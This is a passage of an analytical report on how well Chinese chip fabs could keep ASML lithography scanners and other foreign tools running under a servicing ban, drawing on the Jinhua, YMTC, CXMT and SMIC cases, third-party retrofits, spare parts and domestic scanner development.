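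In February 2024, an American judge found Jinhua not guilty of stealing Micron's secrets, as the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reported. The verdict did not in itself lift the export restrictions, which the Commerce Department had imposed separately. The restart had begun more than a year before the verdict.

Jinhua probably makes its 25-nanometre chip on immersion scanners with multi-patterning, seven years after ASML's engineers left. The name of a DRAM process roughly matches its half-pitch, and 25 nanometres is too fine for a single immersion exposure. If ASML never came back, this would be the closest known case to Chinese engineers running ASML scanners without its help. But Dutch law did not forbid ASML to return, and it is unclear whether it did. The scanners also stood idle for much of those seven years, which wears out a laser far less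 than production does.

### The American withdrawal of October 2022

American suppliers began pulling staff out of China when the US-persons rule of October 2022 took effect, according to Fortune (2024), and ASML told its American employees to stop working with Chinese customers. Dutch and Japanese engineers kept servicing many machines. McGuire (2025) told Congress that advanced Chinese fabs were still getting machines, components and servicing from allied countries.

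The fabs also kept the American machines they already owned. Fortune's sources said SMIC had obtained American equipment before the ban and used it to make the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a phone released in August 2023.

The early damage was to new plants. According to a 2023 news report reposted on 6do.world, the controls had delayed expansion at China's three state-backed memory companies, including YMTC and CXMT. Technicians delivering equipment to YMTC's second plant did not know when it would start up. The controls had also stopped sales of new American machines to such plants, so lost servicing explains at most part of the delays. It is unclear how much production the existing plants lost in those months.

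**YMTC** is the hardest test of whether a fab can manage without American engineers. It makes NAND flash, which stacks memory cells in hundreds of layers, so production depends less on lithography than on etching and deposition, the specialities of Lam and Applied Materials. In December 2022 the Commerce Department also put YMTC on the Entity List, which restricted the supply of American parts to all its production lines.

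Almost two years later, YMTC had products with 232 layers, far above the American threshold of 128. TechNode (2024), citing Bloomberg and TechInsights, reported that YMTC had moved major production steps to machines from the Chinese toolmakers AMEC, Naura and Piotech but still relied on key machines from ASML and Lam. YMTC was therefore still using Lam's machines for essential work long after Lam's engineers had to leave.

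Global Times' *Two memory chipmakers push ahead with IPOs* (2026), an article in a state newspaper, cites an anonymous source as saying that YMTC made more than 10% of the world's NAND flash in the first quarter of 2026, and that its revenue more than doubled from a year earlier to over 20 billion yuan. The share of output is the more useful number, because rising memory prices would have lifted revenue anyway. YMTC is expanding again and plans to use half the capacity of a new plant for DRAM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*.

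In 2023 the Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Semiconductor Memory* forecast that export restrictions would significantly slow CXMT's plans, because the company would struggle to get equipment support for its newer process. CXMT's production then doubled, from 100,000 wafers a month in early 2024 to 200,000 in the first quarter of 2025, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication. By July 2026 the company was expanding towards 350,000 (Li, 2026, *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*). Its share of the world DRAM market reached 10% in the second quarter of 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese memory chipmaker narrows gap to global top three*).

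Those wafer counts overstate CXMT's success in the early years. TrendForce reported that CXMT had enough capacity in 2024 to make about 10% of the world's DRAM, but that low production quality kept its market share much smaller. The company also lost nearly 6 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, on revenue of 32 billion.

CXMT is a weaker test than YMTC of what happens when suppliers withdraw support, because it stayed off the Entity List. Its first products were roughly equivalent to 27-nanometre memory, which the 2022 rule did not count as advanced. American companies may therefore have been able to keep servicing some of its production lines.

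**SMIC.** American support for SMIC never stopped all at once. The Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but the House Select Committee on the CCP found that the department kept granting licences for equipment under a permissive policy. An article in the China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, says SMIC was able to make the Mate 60 Pro's processor as a direct result of this loose licensing.

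The phone is weak evidence of how long unserviced machines last. Chips of this kind take months to make, so SMIC must have started the first ones well within a year of the American withdrawal. Later production is better evidence, and Chinese fabs were approaching the 5-nanometre class by October 2026.

Yields are harder to follow because SMIC does not publish them for its advanced lines. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield* quotes Donnie Teng, an analyst at Nomura Securities, who put SMIC's 7-nanometre yield at about 50% in 2023. The loss of KLA's engineers would be most likely to show in yields, since a fab with poorly calibrated inspection machines can process just as many wafers while more of the chips fail.

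| | State of the fab | Who left | What remained | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jinhua, 2018** | Pilot line, months from full production | American toolmakers, ASML and UMC | Delivered machines, state money, some Chinese suppliers | Closed in about five months. Small batches of DRAM by January 2025 |
| **YMTC, 2022** | One plant running, a second being fitted out | American toolmakers | Dutch and Japanese support, American machines already bought | Second plant delayed. Over 10% of world NAND output in early 2026 |
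| **CXMT, 2022** | Running and expanding | American toolmakers, at advanced lines | Dutch and Japanese support, probably some American support | Expansion delayed. 10% of the DRAM market in mid-2026 |
| **SMIC, 2022** | Running, with 7-nanometre chips already on sale | American toolmakers, at advanced lines | Dutch and Japanese support, American equipment under licence for some uses | 7-nanometre phone processors in 2023, close to 5 nanometres by late 2026 |

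### Why Jinhua closed and the others grew

A fab that is already running has a working process and staff who carry it out. If a toolmaker's engineers leave, it loses their help with faults and adjustments. Jinhua, by contrast, was still waiting for machines, calibration and the process itself. YMTC's two plants lost American support at the same time, but the clearest reports of disruption concern the one it was still fitting out.

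It also mattered which suppliers remained. Jinhua lost ASML, UMC and the American toolmakers in less than two weeks, but advanced-node fabs could still turn to Tokyo Electron after 2022. The House Select Committee found that non-American toolmakers substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened its controls on American toolmakers.

Some American equipment also remained available. According to the committee, Lam may have shifted some sales in 2023 and 2024 away from companies that were already restricted and toward newer Chinese companies that took their place. The government did not restrict the newer companies until later, possibly December 2024. The committee does not accuse Lam of breaking the law. But if parts or machines reached advanced fabs by this route, the fabs were less isolated than one would expect from the rules.

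Jinhua had almost no warning. Applied Materials shipped components to it as late as 20 September 2018, less than six weeks before the ban. SMIC had nearly two years between its addition to the US Entity List and the 2022 rule, and Chinese chipmakers had seen what happened to Jinhua. Chinese companies then bought more from foreign toolmakers, though it is not known how much they spent on spare parts.

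Jinhua had plenty of state backing. China's five-year plan mentioned the company by name, and the local government assigned a vice-mayor to oversee the project. But money could not quickly replace 200 engineers who knew the process. By the time Jinhua restarted, China had more people with the right experience. The restart began when Huawei sent engineers to Jinhua. Huawei has hired hundreds of engineers who once worked at TSMC, Intel, Applied Materials and KLA, according to Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess*.

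In April 2026 the Commerce Department told Lam, Applied Materials, KLA and other companies of new limits on shipping equipment and materials to two Hua Hong plants, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China* (2026). Officials believed the plants might be involved in making China's most advanced chips. It is too soon to see the effect on production, but the two plants may show whether new fabs are still as vulnerable as Jinhua was.

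The other project is a DRAM fab in Shenzhen that Huawei and the memory maker SwaySure have reportedly begun to build. DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026) gives a target of 140,000 wafers a month, starting with a 28-nanometre process. SwaySure has been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the partners are planning to start production under the kind of restriction that stopped Jinhua. If they reach volume production, that will suggest Jinhua's case reflected the conditions of 2018 more than what generally happens when suppliers leave a new fab.

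### What the growth figures can hide

Rising output does not prove that the old machines kept working. CXMT went from 100,000 wafers a month to 200,000 in about a year. If breakdowns had cut its original capacity by a fifth over that year, it could have reached the same total by adding capacity for 120,000 wafers a month instead of 100,000, and outsiders would have seen the same doubling.

The previous section's model of 100 scanners indicates how large a hidden decline could be. In its central case, about 43% of the fleet is available after four years without support. Etching and deposition machines age differently from scanners, so this figure does not apply to them directly. But even if YMTC's American machines had declined that fast since 2022, new Japanese and Chinese machines could have more than made up for the loss. Maintenance records showing how often each American machine stopped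 and where its parts came from would be better evidence, but Chinese fabs have no reason to publish them.

There is also no way to observe how these companies would have done with full American support. YMTC might have opened its second plant sooner, and SMIC might have had higher yields. Both companies grew, but they might have produced a good deal more without the controls.

### Testing the one-year forecasts

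Unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk made the strongest forecast, that machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron would be inoperable within a year of a servicing ban. The forecast covers etching and deposition machines as well as scanners. YMTC's experience is a close precedent for etching machines, and it is strong evidence against the forecast. YMTC still relied on Lam's machines 23 months after American suppliers withdrew their support. Some of those machines may have been newer purchases or may have received parts through intermediaries, but YMTC probably could not have kept producing if most of its American machines had stopped within the first year.

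CNAS forecast that China's immersion scanners would degrade significantly in a year without servicing. ASML has continued to service them, so the forecast has not been tested, and the record is also compatible with a slower decline.

Predictions about Chinese memory makers have a mixed record. In November 2018, analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected both Jinhua and CXMT, then known as Hefei Changxin, to be forced out of the market. That prediction held for Jinhua for several years but was wrong about CXMT, partly because Washington never cut CXMT off as it had Jinhua. Some people at the time feared it would. The 2023 forecast that CXMT's plans would slow significantly also looks too pessimistic about volume, though it may have been right about the newer process.

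In November 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued against a ban by citing the experience of other toolmakers. He said that some of their machines had lost the manufacturer's service, but the fabs using them carried on as normal (王, 2026, *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*). If ASML left, he said, someone else would immediately start servicing its machines under another brand. Fouquet has more than €1 billion a year of business to protect, and the article does not name any of the fabs, but his description of other companies' machines fits what is known about YMTC. His claim that someone else would service ASML's scanners is a prediction.

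### How far the precedents apply to scanners

Scanners would probably be harder to keep running than etching and deposition machines, because their lenses, sensors and laser modules are harder to copy than the parts those machines use up. Fabs that lost Lam's support could also gradually move the work to Tokyo Electron's machines or Chinese ones, as YMTC partly did. No comparable replacement for ASML's immersion scanners is available to them in large numbers, and the MATCH Act would restrict Nikon's servicing too.

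The American suppliers also withdrew while ASML was still servicing the scanners. A fab whose lithography works well can put its engineers to work on a faulty etching machine, and can more easily tell which machine is causing defects. If ASML and Tokyo Electron left together, the same engineers would have to deal with faults in both kinds of machine, and some faults would be harder to trace.

In other respects, Chinese fabs would be much better placed to withstand a ban than Jinhua was. The scanners at SMIC and the memory makers are already installed and calibrated, the processes work, and the owners have had years of warning. New production lines that still need scanners set up would probably be hurt first, as in both earlier withdrawals. How long the existing lines could keep running depends on which repairs Chinese engineers can already do without ASML.

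## Reports of repair and upgrading without the manufacturer

Independent engineers have replaced major parts of ASML scanners in Chinese fabs, and the machines reportedly worked better afterwards. This is the best evidence that Chinese fabs could do some skilled maintenance without ASML. However, ASML was still servicing scanners in China at the time, and there is much less evidence about where fabs would get lasers, lenses and software if ASML left.

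### The Financial Times report on upgraded scanners

On 19 December 2025 Eleanor Olcott reported in the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that fabs making advanced phone and AI chips had improved the performance of their older ASML scanners, notably the NXT:1980i. OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines* reproduces the article's opening, and Fudzilla's *China upgrades ASML kit to get around US controls* (2025) gives a fuller account.

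The fabs bought better wafer stages, lenses and sensors abroad from dealers on the secondary market rather than from the manufacturer, and third-party engineers fitted them on site. The upgraded scanners could align a chip's layers more precisely, and the paper's sources said this had helped raise the output of AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* adds that the work had gone on for about a year at several leading fabs. Some parts came from dismantled machines outside China, and the engineers included former lithography specialists.

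Neither account gives a figure for the improvement, but the Dutch export rules suggest its likely size. They put the NXT:1980di in the class of scanners with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, while the newer NXT:2000i achieves 1.4 nanometres. Upgrading an older machine to the newer standard would therefore reduce its overlay by between 0.1 and 1 nanometre.

Even a gain that small can be worth the effort. Suppose a chip goes through 36 critical exposures (a dozen layers with three exposures each) and misalignment ruins 1% of chips at each exposure. About 70% of the chips would survive. If better alignment cut the loss to 0.5% per exposure, about 83% would survive, and the fab would get a fifth more working chips from the same wafers. These loss rates are invented, but multi-patterning does multiply small errors this way.

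ASML replied that it obeys the law and does not support upgrades that take a machine beyond the permitted performance, but it did not deny that the upgrades had happened. Its licences reportedly forbid it to improve overlay at all, so it had good reason to distance itself from the work.

### How far to trust the report

The central claim is credible because several sources described the work, ASML did not dispute it, and toolmakers design many scanner parts to be replaceable. But the later accounts add little confirmation, since they all seem to rely on the same newspaper article. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that Chinese fabs had been using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to prepare for a servicing ban. It was probably describing the same retrofits, although the original sources had mentioned better performance, not preparation for a ban.

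It is also unclear which companies were involved. Tom's Hardware includes SMIC's fabs among those doing the work. Fudzilla says that SMIC and Huawei both run 7-nanometre lines on older ASML machines, but that it is uncertain whether both obtained the full set of parts. The number of upgraded scanners is unknown too, so the work could be anything from an experiment on five machines to an upgrade of a hundred, which would be a large part of the fleet.

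The two accounts also differ on the optics. Fudzilla mentions lenses, while Tom's Hardware mentions "optical elements", which could be much smaller components. Replacing the main projection lens of an immersion scanner outside ASML's own workshops would be a remarkable feat, much harder than replacing the optics in an alignment sensor.

The claim about AI chips is the hardest to check. China's newest production lines use ASML's NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, many of which arrived before the Dutch government stopped their export. These machines would have raised output even without upgrades to the older ones. TechInsights found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor came from the most advanced Chinese process so far. The processor is good physical evidence of what SMIC can make, but it does not show whether the scanner that printed it had a second-hand stage.

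ASML's engineers were also still allowed to maintain scanners in Chinese fabs while outside engineers upgraded them. A fab could therefore give the outside engineers one difficult job and leave ASML to handle the laser, the electronics and routine faults. It is not known whether ASML serviced the upgraded machines. If it did, the retrofits are evidence that outsiders can improve a well-maintained scanner, which is easier than keeping a whole fleet running.

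### Engineers who could change employer

Labour is probably the easiest part of ASML's service to replace, because most of its service engineers in China are local. According to ChinaTalk, toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. Fabs could hire these engineers directly, though ChinaTalk expects them to earn higher salaries.

ASML has about 1,600 employees in China, an unknown share of whom are field engineers. If fabs hired a quarter of all 1,600, they would gain 400 people, more than one for each immersion scanner in the country. Confidentiality agreements might restrict what former employees could do, but ASML would probably have to enforce those agreements in Chinese courts against companies the state considers strategically important.

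The local engineers may not be able to fix every kind of fault. Even ASML's own team in Arizona passes about 5% of problems to colleagues elsewhere. If former ASML engineers in China also solved 95% of faults, and each scanner had ten faults a year, about 170 faults a year would go unsolved across the fleet. The engineers would solve some of these in time, but others would need a drawing, a password or a record of an earlier fault that only ASML has.

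Some fabs may already be building up their own maintenance teams. *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 快科技, says they are doing so faster than before, but it gives no source and names no fab. The claim is plausible because the threat of a ban has been public since 2024, but the article is weak evidence of how far the fabs have got.

### Stockpiles and second-hand parts

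TrendForce expects fabs to respond to a ban by stocking more parts in advance and hiring third-party maintenance firms. The number and mix of parts they already hold are unknown. The mix matters as much as the number, because extra sensors cannot replace a missing laser chamber.

The retrofits show that fabs can also get some major parts that the manufacturer has refused to supply, but not that the supply is large. Few immersion scanners are available to dismantle for parts, because nearly all of ASML's machines are still in use and immersion scanners are among the newer ones. 快科技's *ASML总裁急了* (2026) says that Nikon and other rivals of ASML are competing for the trade in used equipment and refurbished parts, but it gives no source.

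Even a modest supply would make a difference over several years. Suppose dealers abroad supply 25 suitable parts a year to the fleet in the earlier model of 100 scanners, which starts with 100 spares and needs 100 a year. The original stock then lasts 16 months instead of 12, and the number of machines still working after that is:

N(t) = 25 + 75 × e^(−(t − 1.33) / 4)

The fleet shrinks towards 25 machines instead of towards zero, because 25 new parts a year are enough to keep 25 machines running indefinitely.

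| Suitable parts arriving each year | Fleet availability after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 55% | 33% |
| **25 per 100 scanners** | 67% | 49% |

For all 343 immersion scanners, the same rate would mean about 86 parts a year. That is small compared with ASML's normal deliveries, but each part would have to be the right one and in good condition. A used wafer stage may have years of wear, and a used laser chamber may be near the end of its life.

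Foreign governments could also interrupt this supply. McGuire, who supports tighter controls, considers components from allied countries essential to advanced Chinese fabs. Second-hand parts from abroad let a fab bypass the manufacturer but still leave it dependent on foreign supply. However, Tom's Hardware points out that officials find it even harder to tell repairs from upgrades when a third party does the work.

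Chinese fabs may already have had to do without some American parts. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's former chief executive, Peter Wennink, said the company could service most machines in China but not with American spare parts. If so, whenever an American part failed, the affected fabs have been using parts in stock, parts from other countries or their own repairs. Their scanners evidently still print chips, but fabs do not publish how often one has stood idle for lack of a part.

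### Lasers and other Chinese-made parts

The laser is the most important test of Chinese-made parts because its chamber wears out on a fairly predictable schedule. ChinaTalk suggests that excimer lasers from the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser could replace the light sources in ASML's scanners. This is unproven, since ChinaTalk gives no data on the lasers' power, stability or lifetime.

The laser is a separate module, and ASML's scanners already accept lasers from two competing makers, which helps RSLaser. But a third supplier would have to match the existing lasers' speed, steady pulse energy and narrow range of wavelengths all at once. Its laser would also have to exchange signals with the scanner, which controls when the laser fires.

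RSLaser could remove the most urgent shortage by supplying just a replacement chamber that fitted a Cymer laser, and the fab could keep the rest of the laser. An unauthorised supplier might have a leaked drawing that gives the shape of an electrode, but it would still have to run chambers for months to learn which alloy and surface treatment let the electrode survive tens of billions of discharges.

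Chinese suppliers may find it as difficult to make enough chambers as to make good ones. If each of 343 scanners needed a new chamber every year, the suppliers would have to deliver about 29 a month. That number would fall to about 17 if the chambers lasted as long as Gigaphoton's.

China's first domestic immersion scanners give some idea of the state of its parts industry, since their builders have strong reason to use Chinese parts where they can. Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, a summary of news reports, says most of the components are domestic but some critical ones still come from Japan. Delays at local suppliers have also held back production in 2026. The maker planned only about five machines for the year, according to Reuters. Suppliers that struggle to equip five scanners are unlikely to be ready to support more than 300, although making one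 replacement part in quantity is simpler than supplying a complete machine.

The lens is harder to replace. The Next Web's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* describes another Financial Times investigation, which found that the flagship Chinese scanner uses Zeiss projection lenses. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so the lenses probably came from ASML machines or from stocks of parts for them. If so, Chinese engineers can mount a Zeiss lens in their own machine, which takes considerable skill, but their suppliers cannot yet make one as good. A used lens that goes into a new Chinese scanner also can't be used to repair an old ASML one.

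Lenses rarely fail, so a shortage of them would take years to affect much of the fleet. Laser parts would run short much sooner, but a Chinese substitute seems more likely for them than for lenses.

Cymer and Gigaphoton might be able to continue deliveries after a ban on servicing. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is too vague to tell. For the fabs the bill covers, though, its limits on goods would clearly apply to a laser made in California. Whether Gigaphoton could keep delivering would depend on what Japan agreed to and how strictly the United States enforced the FDPR.

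### Software and calibration

A replacement stage is useless until engineers have calibrated the scanner to it. A Chinese columnist who writes as Chengwa, and whose account Asia Times summarises, says that dismantling a scanner can let in particles, disturb the interferometers (instruments that use light to measure the stage's position) and destroy the reference points from which the machine measures. Chengwa says that engineers need the manufacturer's software keys and procedures to correct this, and that field engineers cannot easily restore the alignment after removing a stage.

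The problems that Chengwa, a pseudonymous commentator, raises are real, but the retrofits count against the strongest version of the argument. If outside engineers fitted new stages and the scanners then aligned layers more precisely, the calibration must have succeeded. The engineers may have had access to ASML's software, worked out their own procedures or relied on what former specialists remembered. Tom's Hardware also lists control subsystems among the replaced parts, and replacing those may have helped the engineers avoid mismatched versions.

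Success with the NXT:1980i may not carry over to newer models. The NXT:1980i is an older design that many engineers have worked on. The NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i have different stages and tighter tolerances, and engineers have fewer retired ones to practise on.

Supporting a machine for years also takes more than calibrating it once. None of the retrofit accounts describes a fab renewing an expired licence key, reading locked diagnostic data or correcting a fault in ASML's software. Without ASML's diagnostic data, an independent engineer may be able to replace a part that has obviously failed but struggle to find out why a scanner's overlay worsens by half a nanometre every few days. TrendForce likewise expects third-party firms to have trouble with proprietary software and process parameters, the settings that fit a machine to a particular fab's production. If ASML stopped renewing keys that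 scanners need for ordinary operation, engineers would also have to bypass its locks.

### The scanner that engineers reportedly broke

A story from October 2025 suggests that Chinese engineers are less capable than the retrofits imply. Brandon Weichert, a senior editor at The National Interest, an American foreign policy magazine, wrote on X that a Chinese customer had asked ASML to repair a broken DUV machine. He said ASML's technicians found that the Chinese had taken it apart, failed to put it back together properly and damaged it. Weichert thought they were trying to learn how to build more advanced machines of their own. He did not know whether ASML had repaired it.

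Asia Times, which reported the post, said that no other source could verify it. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) attributes the story to sources cited by The National Interest, but Weichert works for that magazine, so this is not independent support. The story does not identify the customer, the model or the date, which makes it much weaker than the Financial Times report, which is based on accounts from several people and includes a response from ASML.

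The story could be true, since a scanner contains parts that have to sit within nanometres of their correct positions, and a team dismantling one for the first time could easily ruin it. But taking a whole machine apart to copy it differs from repairing it. A service engineer replaces one module and disturbs the rest as little as possible. Even if the story is true, other Chinese teams could still have replaced stages and sensors successfully.

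The call to ASML would also be evidence that, in 2025, at least one Chinese owner still needed the manufacturer for a serious fault. It would not show that the fab was unable to fix the fault itself, because a fab that could call ASML had little reason to spend months finding its own solution.

### Fouquet's claim that others would take over

Fouquet's prediction that another brand would service ASML's scanners as soon as the company left was part of a broader argument about export controls. He was speaking with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, at an event held by the news outlet Semafor. According to 王's article, Fouquet argued that governments should neither release a technology too quickly nor withhold it completely, because customers who can get nothing will develop their own. 快科技 reports that he compared a complete cut-off to leaving people in a desert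 without food, which would make them start growing their own sooner.

Fouquet has a commercial interest in making a ban look futile. ASML has lobbied against restrictions for years, and his predecessor, Wennink, argued that they did nothing for Western security. But Fouquet also has a reason not to exaggerate how easily others could do the work, since customers everywhere pay ASML for service in the belief that nobody else can match it. His claim therefore deserves some weight, though less than maintenance records from the fabs would.

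He did not say who the successor would be. 快科技 added its own suggestions of Nikon, Canon and Chinese companies. Of the two Japanese companies, only Nikon makes immersion scanners. @lithos_graphein considers them as good as ASML's, so Nikon's engineers would understand most of the technology. However, the MATCH Act would press Japan to restrict Nikon too, which would leave independent contractors and Chinese toolmakers as candidates.

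@lithos_graphein expects the work to go to Shanghai Aishengna, the company behind the new Chinese immersion scanner. He values the ASML fleet at more than $25 billion, or about $70 million a machine, so its owners would pay well to keep it running. Aishengna would have engineers who know immersion lithography, but it would also need them to get its own scanners working.

A successor could probably send engineers to fabs within days or weeks. Many would be the same people who service the scanners now, and they could clean, inspect and adjust machines and fit parts already in stock. In that sense, Fouquet is probably right that servicing would resume at once. Keeping the scanners running would become harder some months later, when the first laser chambers wore out and the fabs had to use spares, find used ones or rely on Chinese replacements of unknown quality. YMTC's experience with Lam's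 machines is only a partial guide, because the consumable parts in etching machines are easier to copy.

Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger* reports that ASML plans to use a new facility in Beijing for maintenance and refurbishment. This suggests that ASML expects Chinese customers to keep valuing its support, and that replacement service would be worse. Fouquet could still be right, because a fab may strongly prefer the manufacturer and still be able to survive without it. TrendForce expects losing the manufacturer's support to reduce efficiency, yield and the share of capacity that fabs can use. The evidence from the retrofits fits that forecast better than it fits either an immediate shutdown or production continuing as normal.

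## Chinese-made replacements and whether a service ban would speed them

Servicing stops being a source of leverage once Chinese fabs can manage without the foreign machines. They have made good progress toward this in etching and deposition but not in lithography. A Chinese state company began producing immersion scanners in 2026, but it planned only about five that year, and the fabs have hundreds of foreign ones to replace. ASML says a service ban would speed up the switch to Chinese machines, while supporters of a ban say it would slow the switch down.

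### The first Chinese immersion scanners

On 27 July 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that production of Chinese immersion scanners had begun. Reuters' *China begins making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools, The Information reports* said the maker planned about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. A day later, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* named the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, citing one anonymous source. Founded in August 2023, Aishengna has two state-owned shareholders and 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of registered capital. It took in teams from Yuliangsheng, a startup linked to Huawei, and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which was founded in 2002 to build Chinese scanners.

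Accounts of deliveries conflict. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines. Three months later, Chiu wrote that China's leading chipmakers might receive one by the end of the year. However, he cited the July Reuters story and may have missed more recent news.

The Financial Times reported a higher figure in September, saying that Yuliangsheng would build 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). The two plans may overlap, since Aishengna reportedly absorbed Yuliangsheng's teams, and the 12 may include prototypes. SMIC and other fabs have bought some of these machines and are testing them, but they still use ASML's for production.

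Even 12 machines would be few. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, so five machines would equal about 4% of its output and 12 about 9%. China imported 95 DUV machines that year, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). ASML plans to raise its immersion capacity by 30% in 2027. If it does, Aishengna's 20 machines that year would equal about 12% of ASML's capacity.

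### How good they are

Aishengna has not published its scanner's throughput or overlay. Press reports call it a 28-nanometre machine, meaning it can make chips of that generation without multi-patterning. SMIC hopes to use multi-patterning to make 7-nanometre chips on it, as it already does on ASML's scanners. For now, engineers are testing the Chinese machines on simpler chips.

The Financial Times compared the design to ASML's NXT:1950i, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* dates to 2008. The investment bank UBS puts China's capabilities at about ASML's level in 2004, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). If the NXT:1950i is the right comparison, overlay error would be around 3 nanometres, typical of ASML's immersion scanners in 2010. That is twice the error of ASML's better current models and would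 make the densest layers of a 7-nanometre chip very hard to print.

A prototype that prints well can still fail in production. JP Morgan analysts told clients that the important measures are yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs. TrendForce, citing an earlier Financial Times story, says new DUV machines usually need at least a year of adjustment before they are stable enough for production. On that schedule, machines that reached fabs in late 2026 would do little useful work before 2028.

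SMEE also has an immersion scanner, which it said this year was in the final stage of customer validation. The company claims that more than 90% of the key components in its machines for wafer fabs are Chinese and that this equipment is moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). The 90% figure may also cover simpler scanners. It is also a poor measure of dependence, because a machine with 90% Chinese parts would still rely on foreign suppliers if the lens were among the other 10%. SMEE's record is another reason for caution. A dry scanner it prototyped in 2011 never achieved sustained sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, and in 2023 one of its shareholders announced a 28-nanometre machine and then retracted the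 claim.

The lens and the light source are the weakest parts of the Chinese machines, and Huawei is investing in suppliers of both. The Next Web reports that a Huawei-backed fund paid about $15 million in 2023 for 37% of Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, an optics maker. That is very little money for replacing Zeiss as a lens supplier.

Fabs that switched to Chinese scanners would still depend on Japan for other equipment and materials. Each scanner works alongside a track, a machine that coats the wafer with light-sensitive resist and develops the pattern after exposure. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the resist for immersion lithography. Tokyo Electron had 89% of the track market in 2022, so its servicing would still give Japan some leverage over a fab that had replaced every ASML machine.

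### When good enough scanners might arrive

UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion scanners within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese technology industry association, expects the country's lithography industry to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030, according to the state-run Global Times article *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026).

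AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026 by a group that forecasts developments in AI, gives a later date for a harder goal. It expects Chinese scanners capable of 7-nanometre production to enter large-scale commercial use between 2032 and 2038. It reaches this range in two ways:

- **From the history of the industry.** The first DUV research machine appeared in 1988, and TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018, 30 years later. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Counting instead from each side's first commercial DUV scanner (ASML's in 1991 and SMEE's in 2011) gives 2038.
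- **From the history of ASML's products.** The forecast treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to release the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7-nanometre chips, and TSMC took 11 to start making them. Adding those gaps to 2025 gives 2033 and 2036.

Both methods rely on the history of one company, ASML, and count years in which it had no reason to hurry, because nobody was ready to make 7-nanometre chips in 2010. Chinese toolmakers already have customers who want a machine for making these chips, they know which designs worked, and they can take ASML's scanners apart. The forecasters list most of these advantages, along with help from increasingly capable AI, but also note that Chinese suppliers and fabs have less experience than the ones ASML worked with. A Chinese scanner that can take over 7-nanometre work in quantity therefore seems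 more likely to arrive in the early 2030s than the late 2030s, but one before 2030 would be a surprise.

A Chinese EUV machine would make immersion scanners less important, but it is further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within a decade, and AI Futures Project expects large-scale commercial use between 2037 and 2044.

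### Etching, deposition and the 50% rule

Chinese toolmakers are much stronger outside lithography. In 2025 they won 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases, up from about 10% three years earlier and above the government's target of 30%. Their share differed widely by type of machine:

| Type of machine | Chinese makers' share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|
| **Etching and deposition** | Over 40% |
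| **Measurement** | 25% |
| **Lithography** | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |

Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, became the world's fifth-largest toolmaker by sales in 2025, ahead of KLA. YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American companies before the 2022 controls and is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines. But in March, executives from YMTC, Naura and other companies called the Chinese toolmaking industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for consolidation.

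Since the end of 2025 the Chinese government has required fabs to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese makers. A fab can comply without buying one of the new Chinese scanners, although Tom's Hardware says the rule guarantees customers for them. If a fab spends a quarter of its equipment budget on imported lithography machines, it can meet the requirement by buying two-thirds of everything else from Chinese makers. The rule therefore weakens the leverage of Tokyo Electron and the American toolmakers sooner than it weakens ASML's.

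### How long replacing the fleet would take

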